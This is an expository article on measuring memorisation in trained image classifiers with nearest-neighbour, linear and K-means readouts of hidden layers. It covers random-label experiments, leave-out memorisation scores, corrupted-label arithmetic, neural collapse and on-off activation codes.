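# Measuring memorisation in a trained network with nearest-neighbour, linear and K-means readouts of its hidden layers

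## Hidden-layer codes, simple readouts and the meanings of memorisation

A neural network that classifies images is a chain of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the last layer outputs one score per class. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern these computations, until the right class gets the highest score for most or all of the training examples. The network often achieves this by learning patterns that many examples share. It can also memorise an example, which loosely means fitting it without drawing on the others.

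Accuracy on the training set does not show whether a network has learned shared patterns or memorised examples, so researchers have examined its hidden layers, which lie between input and output. They freeze the trained network, record the list of numbers that a hidden layer produces for each image, and fit a very simple classifier to those lists. Then they compare the classifier's accuracy on training images and on images the network never saw. The method takes little computation, and the results are easy to plot layer by layer. How the results bear on memorisation is harder to determine, partly because the word has several meanings.

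### One image and its code

A greyscale image of four pixels has brightness 0.9 at top left, 0.2 at top right, 0.8 at bottom left and 0.1 at bottom right, so it shows a bright vertical bar on the left. A small network with one hidden layer of four units has to sort such images into vertical and horizontal bars. One unit adds the left pixels and subtracts the right ones, which gives 1.4. Another subtracts the bottom row from the top row, which gives 0.2. The other two compute the same differences with the signs reversed, −1.4 and −0.2, and output zero because the units, like those in many modern networks, replace negative results with zero.

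The image's hidden-layer code, the vector of activations it produces at this layer, is therefore (1.4, 0.2, 0, 0). The output layer adds the two left-right units to score "vertical" (1.4) and the two top-bottom units to score "horizontal" (0.2), so the network classifies the image as "vertical". The image's on-off code, which records only which units are active, is (1, 1, 0, 0).

Real codes are much longer. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that a single image yields a few million numbers in the early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier. They proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to the codes of each layer while leaving the network unchanged, and they likened these "probes" to thermometers placed at many points. Here, "readout" means any simple classifier or clustering fitted to hidden-layer codes while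 the network's weights stay fixed.

A readout measures how conveniently a layer arranges information, not how much information the layer holds. Each layer computes its code from the previous one alone, so it cannot add information about the image. Yet when Alain and Bengio fitted linear readouts to ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection, the error on held-out images fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. The pixels already contained the information about the class, but in a form that a linear rule could not use. For the same reason, a readout's failure at some layer does not prove that the layer lost the information.

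### Three readouts on six codes

Suppose that a hidden layer has two units and that six training images produce the codes below. The image with code (2, 2) is labelled "dog", but its code is right beside the cats' codes. The image could be a mislabelled cat or an unusual dog, and we can't tell which from the codes.

| Code | Label | K-NN, K = 3, own code excluded | Line x + y = 3.5 | K-means, two clusters |
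|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| (1, 2) | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| (2, 1) | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| (2, 2) | dog | cat | dog | cat |
| (5, 4) | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| (5, 5) | dog | dog | dog | dog |

A K-nearest-neighbour (K-NN) readout gives a code the most common label among its K nearest stored codes, usually by straight-line distance. For a new image with code (2, 1.8), the nearest stored code is the dog at (2, 2), so K = 1 gives "dog". With K = 3, the neighbours also include the cats at (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the label is "cat". Fitting the readout only requires storing the codes and their labels. If a stored code may count as its own neighbour and no two codes coincide, K = 1 returns every training label correctly, whatever the network has learned. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, therefore took K-NN as the ideal memoriser when they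 compared networks with simpler classifiers.

Logistic regression, the usual linear readout, scores each class by a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. With two classes, one score is enough. If the score for a code (x, y) is s = x + y − 3.5, the probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which exceeds one half when s is positive. The code (2, 2) has s = 0.5 and a probability of 0.62, while (5, 5) has s = 6.5 and a probability of 0.998. Fitting means choosing the weights that make the given labels as probable as possible. With many classes, the probabilities are softmax(Wh + b), where h is the code, W has a row of weights for each class, b has a constant for each class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

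K-means clusters the codes without using their labels. It starts with K centres, assigns each code to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its codes, and repeats until nothing changes. Starting from (1, 1) and (5, 5), it ends with four codes in one cluster, with mean (1.5, 1.5), and two in the other, with mean (5, 4.5). To use the clusters as a classifier, a researcher gives each cluster the most common label among its codes. Different starting centres can produce different clusters, so people usually run K-means several times.

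All three readouts in the table use the same network, but the linear readout fits all six labels while the other two fit five. The exceptional dog lies at a corner of the cat group, so a straight line can separate it from the cats, whereas a vote among its neighbours labels it a cat. Training accuracy therefore depends on the boundaries the readout can form as well as on the network.

### Networks that fit random labels

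Measuring memorisation became pressing after an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that nothing about an image helped to predict its label. They then trained standard networks with the same settings they used for the true labels. A small version of Inception reached 100% training accuracy with either set of labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about what guessing would give, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, with about a million random labels from a thousand classes, Inception v3 still fitted 95.20% of them. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

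Zhang and colleagues also ran intermediate cases, in which they redrew each label at random from all classes with probability p, the corruption degree. On CIFAR-10, one in ten redrawn labels is correct by chance, so a corruption degree of 0.5 leaves about 45% of the labels wrong. Each image then has a true label, which is its correct class, and a given label, which the network is trained to output and which may be wrong. The networks fitted the given labels perfectly at every corruption degree, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as the corruption degree increased.

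Learning theory had an explanation for good test performance, and these results undercut it. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, is the average success with which a class of models can match coin-flip labels σᵢ = ±1 on n examples:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Theory bounds a model's error on new data by its training error plus this quantity, R, and a small correction. If the networks can match any labels, R is close to 1 and the bound allows any error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues from the other direction that a simple model class would have kept training and test error close together, so random labels would have raised the training error, but they did not. The run that generalised and the run that did not had the same architecture, number of weights and training procedure, which leaves the learned weights and the codes they produce as the place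 to look for a difference.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) tested part of the idea that a network trained on random labels works like a lookup table. They trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more. If they had all been returning the label of the closest training image, by some shared measure of distance, they would have agreed on unseen images too. The networks also did not store each image-label pair independently, since the number of passes through the data needed to reach 95% training accuracy fell as the training set grew, towards a limit of about 35.

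### What "memorisation" can mean

*What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) lists six definitions of memorisation in the literature. Three quantities matter most for judging readouts.

**Fitting labels that carry no pattern.** The random-label experiment uses memorisation in this sense, which describes how a network fits a whole set of labels. Researchers measure it as training accuracy on random labels, or on the wrongly labelled part of a corrupted set. Some instead assign arbitrary labels to the training examples of an ordinary network and check how well a readout fits them. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, reached about 70% accuracy on random labels this way, with a network trained only on correct ImageNet labels.

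**The leave-out memorisation score.** Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation for a single example. For a training procedure A, a training set S and its i-th example, with input xᵢ and given label yᵢ, the score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If every network trained with a certain photo predicts its label, and one in ten trained without it does too, the score is 0.9. A typical cat photo scores near zero, because a network can learn to label it from the other cat photos. Feldman notes that the score, averaged over examples and datasets, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. The small Inception network should therefore average about 0.90 on random labels and about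 0.14 on true ones, although it fits both sets of labels completely.

Applying the definition directly would take millions of training runs, because each of 50,000 images would have to be removed in turn, with enough repeats for a standard deviation of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was in the training set for roughly 2,800 networks and absent for the other 1,200, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its score. Refitting only a linear readout on fixed codes took far less computation, but it gave 38 images scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. Images scoring near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. On ImageNet, about 32% of images scored 0.3 or more.

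The score depends on the training procedure as well as the image. Lukasik and colleagues found that the average score on CIFAR-100 rose with network depth up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. Past that depth the networks already fitted all their training images, while their accuracy on left-out images kept improving.

A high memorisation score is not necessarily a fault. A training set might contain thousands of birds seen from the side and only one, correctly labelled, seen from directly below. Networks trained without that photo might well classify it as an aeroplane, so a network has to memorise it to get it right. If the test set contains another bird seen from below, the network may classify it correctly only because it memorised the training photo.

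Feldman turned this intuition into a theorem. The model treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, many of them rare, and assumes that a learner often cannot predict the label of a subpopulation it has never seen. Then

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and τ is the average value of α given that exactly one of the n training examples came from that subpopulation. Where frequencies have a long tail, τ is of the order of 1/n and once-seen examples are common, so the combined loss from not fitting them is substantial. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation,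 and failing to fit them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Some of these examples are useless outliers or errors, but they cannot be distinguished from the useful ones, for the same reason that nobody can classify the dog at (2, 2) from its position. The best policy is therefore to fit them all.

The argument depends on the assumption that single examples matter to their own rare kind. Feldman and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-100 by searching for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% on the whole test set, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the affected test images. Part of this effect is an artefact, since the strongest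 influences nearly always came from near-duplicate photos in the dataset. More than 80% of the influences were weaker than these, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate scenes.

**Keeping information specific to one example.** A label among ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, whereas a CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits in raw form. A model might retain some of that detail, such as the background behind the bird, whether or not it helps with the label. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, explicitly separate this from label memorisation and measure it as

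I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P)

where X is the training set, M the trained model, P the distribution the data came from, and H the remaining uncertainty. An observer who already knows everything general about the data inspects the model, and the formula counts how much more that observer then knows about the particular examples. Brown and colleagues proved that for some natural tasks every near-optimal learner must keep a constant fraction of all the bits in its training set, most of them irrelevant to the task. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate a similar quantity from how much a trained model shortens the description of a text beyond what a reference model already achieves. They put the capacity of GPT-style language models at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

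These quantities can differ even in the simplest learner. A K-NN classifier with K = 1 that works on raw images stores its whole training set, so it keeps all the information specific to each example, and it can fit any labels. Yet a typical cat image in that set has a leave-out score of zero, because if it were removed, its nearest neighbour would be another cat with the same label.

A readout's accuracy can also differ between networks that have memorised equally, judged by the random labels they fitted. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels until it fitted them all. A K-NN readout of its codes, with K = 20, then recovered the true labels of 12.4% of test images, well below the 40.6% it recovered from the same architecture with its initial random weights. They repeated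 the training with randomly cropped, recoloured, flipped and blended versions of the images. The network again fitted every random label, but this time the readout recovered 76.2% of the true test labels. The question is when a readout's accuracy is evidence about any of these three quantities: the fitting of patternless labels, the leave-out score, or the information a network keeps about a single example.

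## Which accuracies to compare, and what each gap means

To interpret a readout's accuracy, you need to know what the readout predicts, which codes it was fitted to, and which codes it was scored on. Anagnostidis and colleagues, for example, trained their networks on random labels but scored their readout on the true ones, so their accuracies measure how well each network groups images by content, not how well it fitted the random labels.

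### Four things a readout can predict

Most studies take the **true label** as the target. High accuracy on new images means that the layer arranges them by class in a form the readout can use, but it does not rule out memorisation. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained a fully connected network on the MNIST handwritten digits after redrawing every training label at random. The network's own test accuracy was at chance level, but a readout they later fitted to the last hidden layer with the true training labels classified 95% of test images correctly. Their readout fits a flat subspace to the codes of each class and assigns a new code to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with it. Some of this accuracy does not come from training, since *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*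 (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports that readouts beat chance even on networks with random initial weights.

Only wrongly labelled training images, where the **given label** differs from the true one, provide evidence of memorisation. A readout can return the given label of a correctly labelled image either by recognising the class or by storing the example. No general pattern predicts the given label of a wrongly labelled image, so a readout can return it only if the network or the readout itself has stored something specific to that image. If a readout instead returns the true class of most wrongly labelled images, the layer still groups them by content.

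A researcher can also assign **arbitrary labels** to a trained network's training images and fit a readout to those labels. The network never saw them, so it cannot have fitted them. A high score means that the codes differ enough from image to image, and the readout is flexible enough, to tell individual images apart. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that readouts could fit such labels well on some networks trained only on true labels, and the random-label heads of Becker and colleagues work on the same principle. A high score alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because a layer that copied its input would also keep all images distinct, including images from outside the training set. A low score means that the codes of different images are nearly identical, or that the readout is too rigid to separate them.

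The last target is **membership**, or whether an image was in the training set. The researcher labels codes "seen" or "unseen", fits a readout to some of each and scores it on the rest. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50%. A higher score shows that training left a trace on the codes of the images it used, provided both groups come from the same source. If they don't, the readout may only be detecting a difference between two photo collections. The trace need not involve the image's label, so a typical cat photo with a leave-out score of zero could still have a recognisable code. A score of 50% shows only that this readout found no trace.

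### Three ways to split the codes

The simplest procedure is to fit the readout to the training codes and score it on the same codes. The resulting accuracy shows whether this kind of boundary can reproduce the training labels at that layer, but it depends on both the network's arrangement of the images and the readout's own capacity. For example, K-NN with K = 1 automatically scores 100% because each code is its own nearest neighbour.

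Fitting on training codes and scoring on test codes removes that trivial success. Ketha and Ramaswamy's 2026 paper compares two accuracies on the same m test images:

readout accuracy = (1/m) Σ 1{r(φ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ}

network accuracy = (1/m) Σ 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

Here φ(xᵢ) is the code of test image xᵢ, r is the readout, f is the complete network, yᵢ is the true label, and 1{...} is one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. The readout and the network are trained on the same corrupted labels, so if the readout is more accurate, better labels can't be the reason. The layer must group new images by class in a way that the rest of the network does not fully use.

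A researcher can also set aside images that the network never trained on, fit the readout to the codes of some, and score it on the rest. The resulting accuracy describes how the layer arranges new images, without using any label the network has fitted.

The accuracy gap between the training codes used to fit the readout and the test codes combines overfitting by the readout and by the network, since neither was fitted to the test data. Fitting the readout to only half of the training codes separates the two effects. The readout is then fitted to neither the other half nor the test codes, so any difference in accuracy between these two groups comes from the network having been trained on the images that produced the held-out training codes.

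A researcher can also keep the test codes fixed and change only the codes used to fit the readout. If fitting on held-out codes gives higher accuracy than fitting on the same number of training codes, with true labels in both cases, then the training codes lie where the codes of new images of the same class do not, and boundaries fitted to them classify new images poorly.

### Ten classes at corruption degree 40%

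Corrupted labels make these comparisons more informative, but they require some arithmetic. With C classes, the expected share of wrong labels at corruption degree p is

p − p/C = p(1 − 1/C)

With ten classes and p = 0.4, the fraction of wrong labels is 0.36. Among 10,000 training images, about 4,000 get a redrawn label. About 400 of those are still correct by chance, and the other 3,600 are wrong. The same corruption degree leaves 39.6% of labels wrong with a hundred classes and 20% with two.

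The table gives the expected scores of four hypothetical readouts. Its last column uses test labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels.

| Behaviour | Given training labels | True training labels | True test labels | Corrupted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the true class | 64% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Lookup table that guesses on new images | 100% | 64% | 10% | 10% |
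| Lookup table for training images, true class for new ones | 100% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Guesses everywhere | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A readout can behave as in the top row without being given the true labels. Within each true class, 64% of the images have the right label, and each of the nine wrong labels covers 4%. If the codes group by true class and a readout pools many of them, a clear majority will have the right label.

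The usual comparison, between accuracy on the given training labels and accuracy on the true test labels, can be very misleading here. A readout that always returns the true class scores 36 points lower on training images than on test images, which looks like a fault in the experiment. A readout that has stored all 3,600 wrong labels but classifies new images correctly has no gap. Ketha and Ramaswamy acknowledge that generalisation would ordinarily mean performance on data corrupted like the training set, but they deliberately use true test labels, which suits their question of whether the layers still organise images by content. However, a gap computed this way no longer measures the extent of overfitting to the training labels.

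Real readouts fall between these extremes, and it helps to score the correctly and wrongly labelled training images separately:

accuracy on given labels = 0.64c + 0.36w

accuracy on true labels = 0.64c + 0.36t

where c is the accuracy on correctly labelled images, w is the share of wrongly labelled images for which the readout returns the given label, and t is the share for which it returns the true one.

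At corruption degree 40%, Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted readouts to the given labels and scored them on the true labels of the same training images. The readout of one layer of the MNIST network scored over 90%. Even if c were 1, t would have to exceed (0.90 − 0.64)/0.36, so the readout returned the true class for at least 72% of the wrongly labelled digits. For a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the score was about 85%, which puts t at 58% or more. For the image classifier AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-100, it was about 60%. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because with a hundred classes 60.4% of the given labels are correct, so a pure lookup table would have scored the same. The test images are better evidence for AlexNet, because on them the readout at the best layer was 53% more accurate than the network, in relative terms.

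### Neural collapse

At the last hidden layer, high accuracy on training codes is close to inevitable. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets and continued well past the point where training error reached zero. The training codes of each class drew together towards a single point, their mean. They called this pattern neural collapse and tracked it with

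tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C

where Σ_W is the covariance of the codes around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, Σ_B⁺ is its pseudoinverse (an inverse restricted to the directions in which the class means vary), tr adds up the diagonal entries, and C is the number of classes. The quantity fell steadily as training went on.

The class means also spread out as evenly as possible. Their distances from the overall mean become nearly equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two, measured at the overall mean, approaches −1/(C − 1) for C classes. With three classes, the means approach an equilateral triangle, and with ten, the angle between any two approaches about 96 degrees. The network's output layer comes to assign each code to the class with the nearest mean.

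Once the training codes of each class nearly coincide, a code's nearest neighbours share its label, linear boundaries separate the classes, and K-means finds the classes if its starting centres are well placed. High readout accuracy on the training codes then only confirms that the network has fitted its training labels. The ResNet models trained by Papyan and colleagues reached training accuracies of about 99.6% or more on every dataset, but their final test accuracy was 99.71% on MNIST, 89.44% on CIFAR-10, 66.21% on CIFAR-100 and 64.45% on ImageNet.

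The codes cluster by the label they were given in training, whether or not it is correct. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, replaced all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained networks of different widths. The wider networks fitted the random labels with fewer errors and also collapsed more strongly. One should therefore expect a training accuracy of 100% at the last layer whether the labels are true, partly wrong or entirely random.

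Collapse has the opposite effect on arbitrary labels assigned after training. If all the codes in a bunch were identical, any readout would give them the same label, and with ten arbitrary labels it could do little better than 10%. So a network that had memorised 50,000 random labels during training could have a very low random-label accuracy at its last layer. Real codes are never exactly identical, so a flexible readout may still use the small differences between them.

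The training score can vary more at earlier layers. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports a preliminary experiment with three hidden layers and 1,000 MNIST images, in which the last hidden layer collapsed first and most tightly, and the first hidden layer collapsed least.

### Do test codes collapse too?

Hui and colleagues distinguished two ways in which the codes of test images might collapse. In strong test collapse, the code of every new image converges to the point for its most probable class. Weak test collapse only requires it to converge to one of the C points, possibly the wrong one. They argued that strong collapse is implausible as a general law, because it would have to hold even for a network trained on ten images, and one could then extract an ideal classifier from those ten. Neither kind occurred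 in any combination of network and dataset they tried. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, for example, the spread of the training codes shrank towards zero while the spread of the test codes levelled off well above it. They concluded that neural collapse is mainly a fact about optimisation.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had reached a more favourable view. They measured how tightly two classes cluster by

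V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where Var₁ and Var₂ are the spreads of the two classes around their means μ₁ and μ₂. They then proved that, with high probability,

V for new images ≤ (V for training images + B)(1 + A)²

A and B reflect the error in estimating means and spreads from a limited sample. They typically shrink as one over the square root of the number of training images per class, so with enough images, collapse on the training set should extend to new images of the same classes.

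These positions are compatible because they concern different limits. Galanti and colleagues let the number of images grow, whereas Hui and colleagues fix it and let training continue. Even if V is zero on the training set, the bound allows new codes a spread of B(1 + A)². Consistent with this, when Hui and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test codes clustered more tightly but did not collapse. Whether collapse accompanies good generalisation also depends on the data. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proved for a three-layer network that training collapse and vanishing test error occur together when the classes are well separated. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, showed that collapse goes with good generalisation only if the signal in the data is strong enough relative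 to the noise.

The extent to which test codes cluster with the training codes can also change during training while training accuracy stays the same. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, trained a four-layer network on MNIST from unusually large initial weights. At first the network separated the training images, but the codes of unseen images were widely scattered, many on the wrong side of the boundary. After 100,000 steps the training codes had contracted to points and the test codes had partly followed. Accuracy was then 100% on the training images and 88% on the test images. A readout's training accuracy would have shown almost none of this improvement.

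Networks do not need tight clusters for good test accuracy, however. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, added a penalty that kept CIFAR-10 networks from clustering their codes, and the networks classified new images as well as before. They also point out that one can construct a network that clusters its training set perfectly but sends test images to the wrong clusters.

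Test codes can, on the other hand, reveal the cost of fitting wrong labels. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes, at corruption degrees from 0.025 to 0.4. With two classes, that makes between 1.25% and 20% of the labels wrong. They measured memorisation as

Σ ‖hᵢ − h*ᵢ‖

summed over the training images with redrawn labels, where hᵢ is the image's code and h*ᵢ is the mean code of test images from its true class. The sum is large when the network moves mislabelled images far from where their content would place them. As it grew, the test codes spread out, and at low to moderate values the relation was roughly linear. The training codes could not have shown this damage, since a network can bunch them tightly under any labels.

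### From a gap to a number of memorised examples

Han and colleagues define the generalisation gap in the standard way, as the expected loss on new examples minus the average loss on the training set. For accuracy, the gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, with both sets of labels produced in the same way. It measures overfitting, or how much better a model does on the labels it has fitted than on new ones.

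Feldman's result shows that this gap equals the average leave-out memorisation score, but the average can hide large differences between images. Suppose that complete networks, rather than readouts, behaved as in the table for the ten-class example, and that the gap were measured with the corrupted test labels. The network that always returns the true class has a gap of zero, and all its leave-out scores are zero. The lookup table that guesses on new images has a gap of 90 points, because removing any image from the training set lowers the chance that the network returns its given label from 100% to 10%. The network that stores its training labels but classifies new images correctly has a gap of 36 points. Its score is 1 for 3,600 images and 0 for the other 6,400, which it would label correctly without having seen them.

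A gap of 36 points could also arise if all 10,000 images had a score of 0.36. If "memorised" means a score above one half, the first network has memorised 3,600 images and the second none. Counting the memorised images requires a score for each image, which can't be worked out from the two overall accuracies.

A readout's gap is even less reliable as a count of memorised examples. Feldman's equality applies when training is repeated from scratch without the example, whereas refitting only the readout leaves the example's influence on the network's weights, and so on every code. This is why Feldman and Zhang's refitted linear readouts missed nearly all the memorised images that full retraining revealed. A readout can also produce a gap through its own overfitting, as K-NN with K = 1 does even on an untrained network.

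## Taking the codes and clustering them: on-off patterns and K-means

Before fitting a readout, a researcher has to decide which numbers make up the code. The decision matters most for K-NN and K-means, because both work only with distances between codes.

### Layer, pooling, scale and threshold

The simplest choice is to take the code from a single layer, but the result then describes only that stage of the computation. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, used the last hidden layer because they expected later layers to relate more closely to the classes. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, joined the units of all layers into one code. In a joined code, a layer with 4,096 units has far more influence on distances than one with 64, so the result mostly describes the widest layers.

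A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each filter, and many researchers pool the grid by replacing it with its average or maximum. Suppose a filter that detects ears outputs (4, 0, 0, 0) on a two-by-two grid when the ear is at top left and (0, 0, 0, 4) when it is at bottom right. The unpooled codes are 5.7 apart, but both average 1, so pooling makes a distance-based readout less sensitive to position. On-off codes need the unpooled grid. The average of non-negative activations is positive if any of them is, so many pooled units would be on for nearly every image.

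Units with large activations dominate the distances that K-means uses. If one unit ranges from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, the code (50, 0) is closer to (52, 1) than to (55, 0). Dividing each unit by its range makes (55, 0) much closer than (52, 1). The network's outputs don't determine which scale is right. For a ReLU unit, which replaces negative results with zero, multiplying the incoming weights and constant by ten and dividing the outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs exactly the same but gives the unit far more influence on K-means. A linear readout is less sensitive to this, since its weights can compensate.

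On-off codes avoid the problem because rescaling a unit by a positive number never switches it on or off. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of units that are on for one image and off for the other. On-off codes also take up little space, so Srivastava and colleagues could store 4,096-unit codes for the whole ImageNet training set in about half a gigabyte.

An on-off code does not record how strongly each unit responds. Srivastava and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy with K-NN readouts on networks whose units compete in small groups, where a unit is "on" if it has the highest value in its group. On CIFAR-10, test error was 9.63% with real-valued codes and 11.36% with on-off codes, compared with 9.94% for the networks. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where error rose from 37.54% with real-valued codes to 43.63% with on-off codes, compared with 34.49%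 for the networks.

Many newer networks use GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU that outputs small negative numbers where ReLU outputs zero. *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026) records the sign of each GELU unit's output as 1, 0 or −1.

### How ReLU units divide the input space

A ReLU unit in the first hidden layer computes w·x + b for an image x, and it is on when the result is positive. The images for which the result is zero form a flat boundary between the images that turn the unit on and those that leave it off. The boundaries of all the layer's units divide the space of possible images into regions, and every image in a region has the same on-off code. Units in later layers divide the space further, but their boundaries can bend where they meet the boundary of an earlier unit, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) explain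 in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*.

Inside a region, the units that are on pass their sums along unchanged and the units that are off contribute nothing. A network with L layers of weights therefore computes a linear function plus a constant:

f(x) = Ax + c, with A = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁

Here W₁ to W_L are the layer weights, each D has the on-off code of one hidden layer on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and c collects the constants. Crossing a boundary changes one of the D matrices, and usually the function too.

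The four-pixel network described earlier has only four regions, because its units compare left with right and top with bottom, each in both directions. The code (1, 1, 0, 0) covers every image that is brighter on the left than on the right and brighter at the top than at the bottom. One such image is the bright bar on the left. Another has pixel values of 0.9 and 0.8 in its top row and 0.2 and 0.1 in its bottom row. Its activations are (0.2, 1.4, 0, 0), so the network classifies it as "horizontal". Two images with the same on-off code can therefore get different classes.

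Papers usually call the pieces linear regions, but they define the term inconsistently. Hanin and Rolnick distinguish activation regions, which have one on-off code each, from linear regions, on which the network computes one linear function. They prove that a network has at least as many activation regions as linear regions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with six units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). The function has three linear pieces, −y, 0 and −x, but the network divides the plane into seven activation regions. Below, "region" means an activation region, because He and colleagues count on-off codes.

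For one hidden layer with m units and n inputs, and boundaries in no special alignment, the number of regions is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) traces this result to work of 2013 that applied Zaslavsky's theorem, a classical result on how flat boundaries divide a space. Three lines in a plane, for example, make 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. If the layer has no more units than inputs, the sum equals 2ᵐ, so every combination of on and off occurs somewhere in the input space.

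### The redundancy ratio

He and colleagues examined how often images share a code. If n images fall in m different regions, then

redundancy ratio = (n − m)/n

The ratio is zero when every image has its own code. If two out of ten images share a code and the other eight each have their own, m is 9 and the ratio is 0.1. He and colleagues formally define the ratio by this formula, but in their conclusion they describe it as the proportion of examples that share a code with others, which would be 0.2 here. Anyone comparing results should check which version a study used.

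They trained fully connected networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, along with five convolutional networks on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. The ratio was almost zero for all the convolutional networks. To find out what affects the ratio, they varied the width of the fully connected networks, training 115 networks with one hidden layer of 3 to 100 units on MNIST and 200 networks with five hidden layers of 10 to 200 units each on CIFAR-10.

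On MNIST the ratio fell from nearly 1 to almost 0 as the layer widened. The limited number of possible codes is enough to explain the high ratio in narrow layers. Three units allow at most 2³ = 8 codes, so with 60,000 training images the ratio is at least (60,000 − 8)/60,000, or 0.9999, whatever the network has learned. With 15 units there are at most 32,768 codes, and the ratio is at least 0.45. A layer needs at least 16 units, which allow 65,536 codes, for every image to have its own.

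The narrowest CIFAR-10 networks already had 50 units, and their ratio was only about 0.1 on the training images and 0.04 on the test images. This gap does not show that the networks treated the two sets differently, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and images in a larger set are more likely to share a code by chance. If each image drew its code at random from a million equally likely ones, the expected ratio would be 0.025 for 50,000 images and 0.005 for 10,000. A fair comparison would need equal numbers of training and test images.

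### Does a unique code mean memorisation?

He and colleagues compare the network to a hash function, which turns each item into a short and nearly unique code. They do not claim that the network sets aside a separate place for each training image, as a lookup table would, even when nearly every image has its own code. They point out that we learn little from uniqueness alone unless images of the same class also have similar codes.

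Their own results count against the inference. In the wider networks the ratio was also close to zero on test images, which the networks were not trained on and so could not have memorised. It was almost zero for an untrained network on MNIST too, because even randomly placed boundaries can cut the space finely enough to separate the images. Peng and colleagues describe the same problem in ranking untrained networks by how many distinct codes they produce. With large inputs or deep networks, the count approaches the number of images for every network, so it doesn't distinguish good networks from bad ones.

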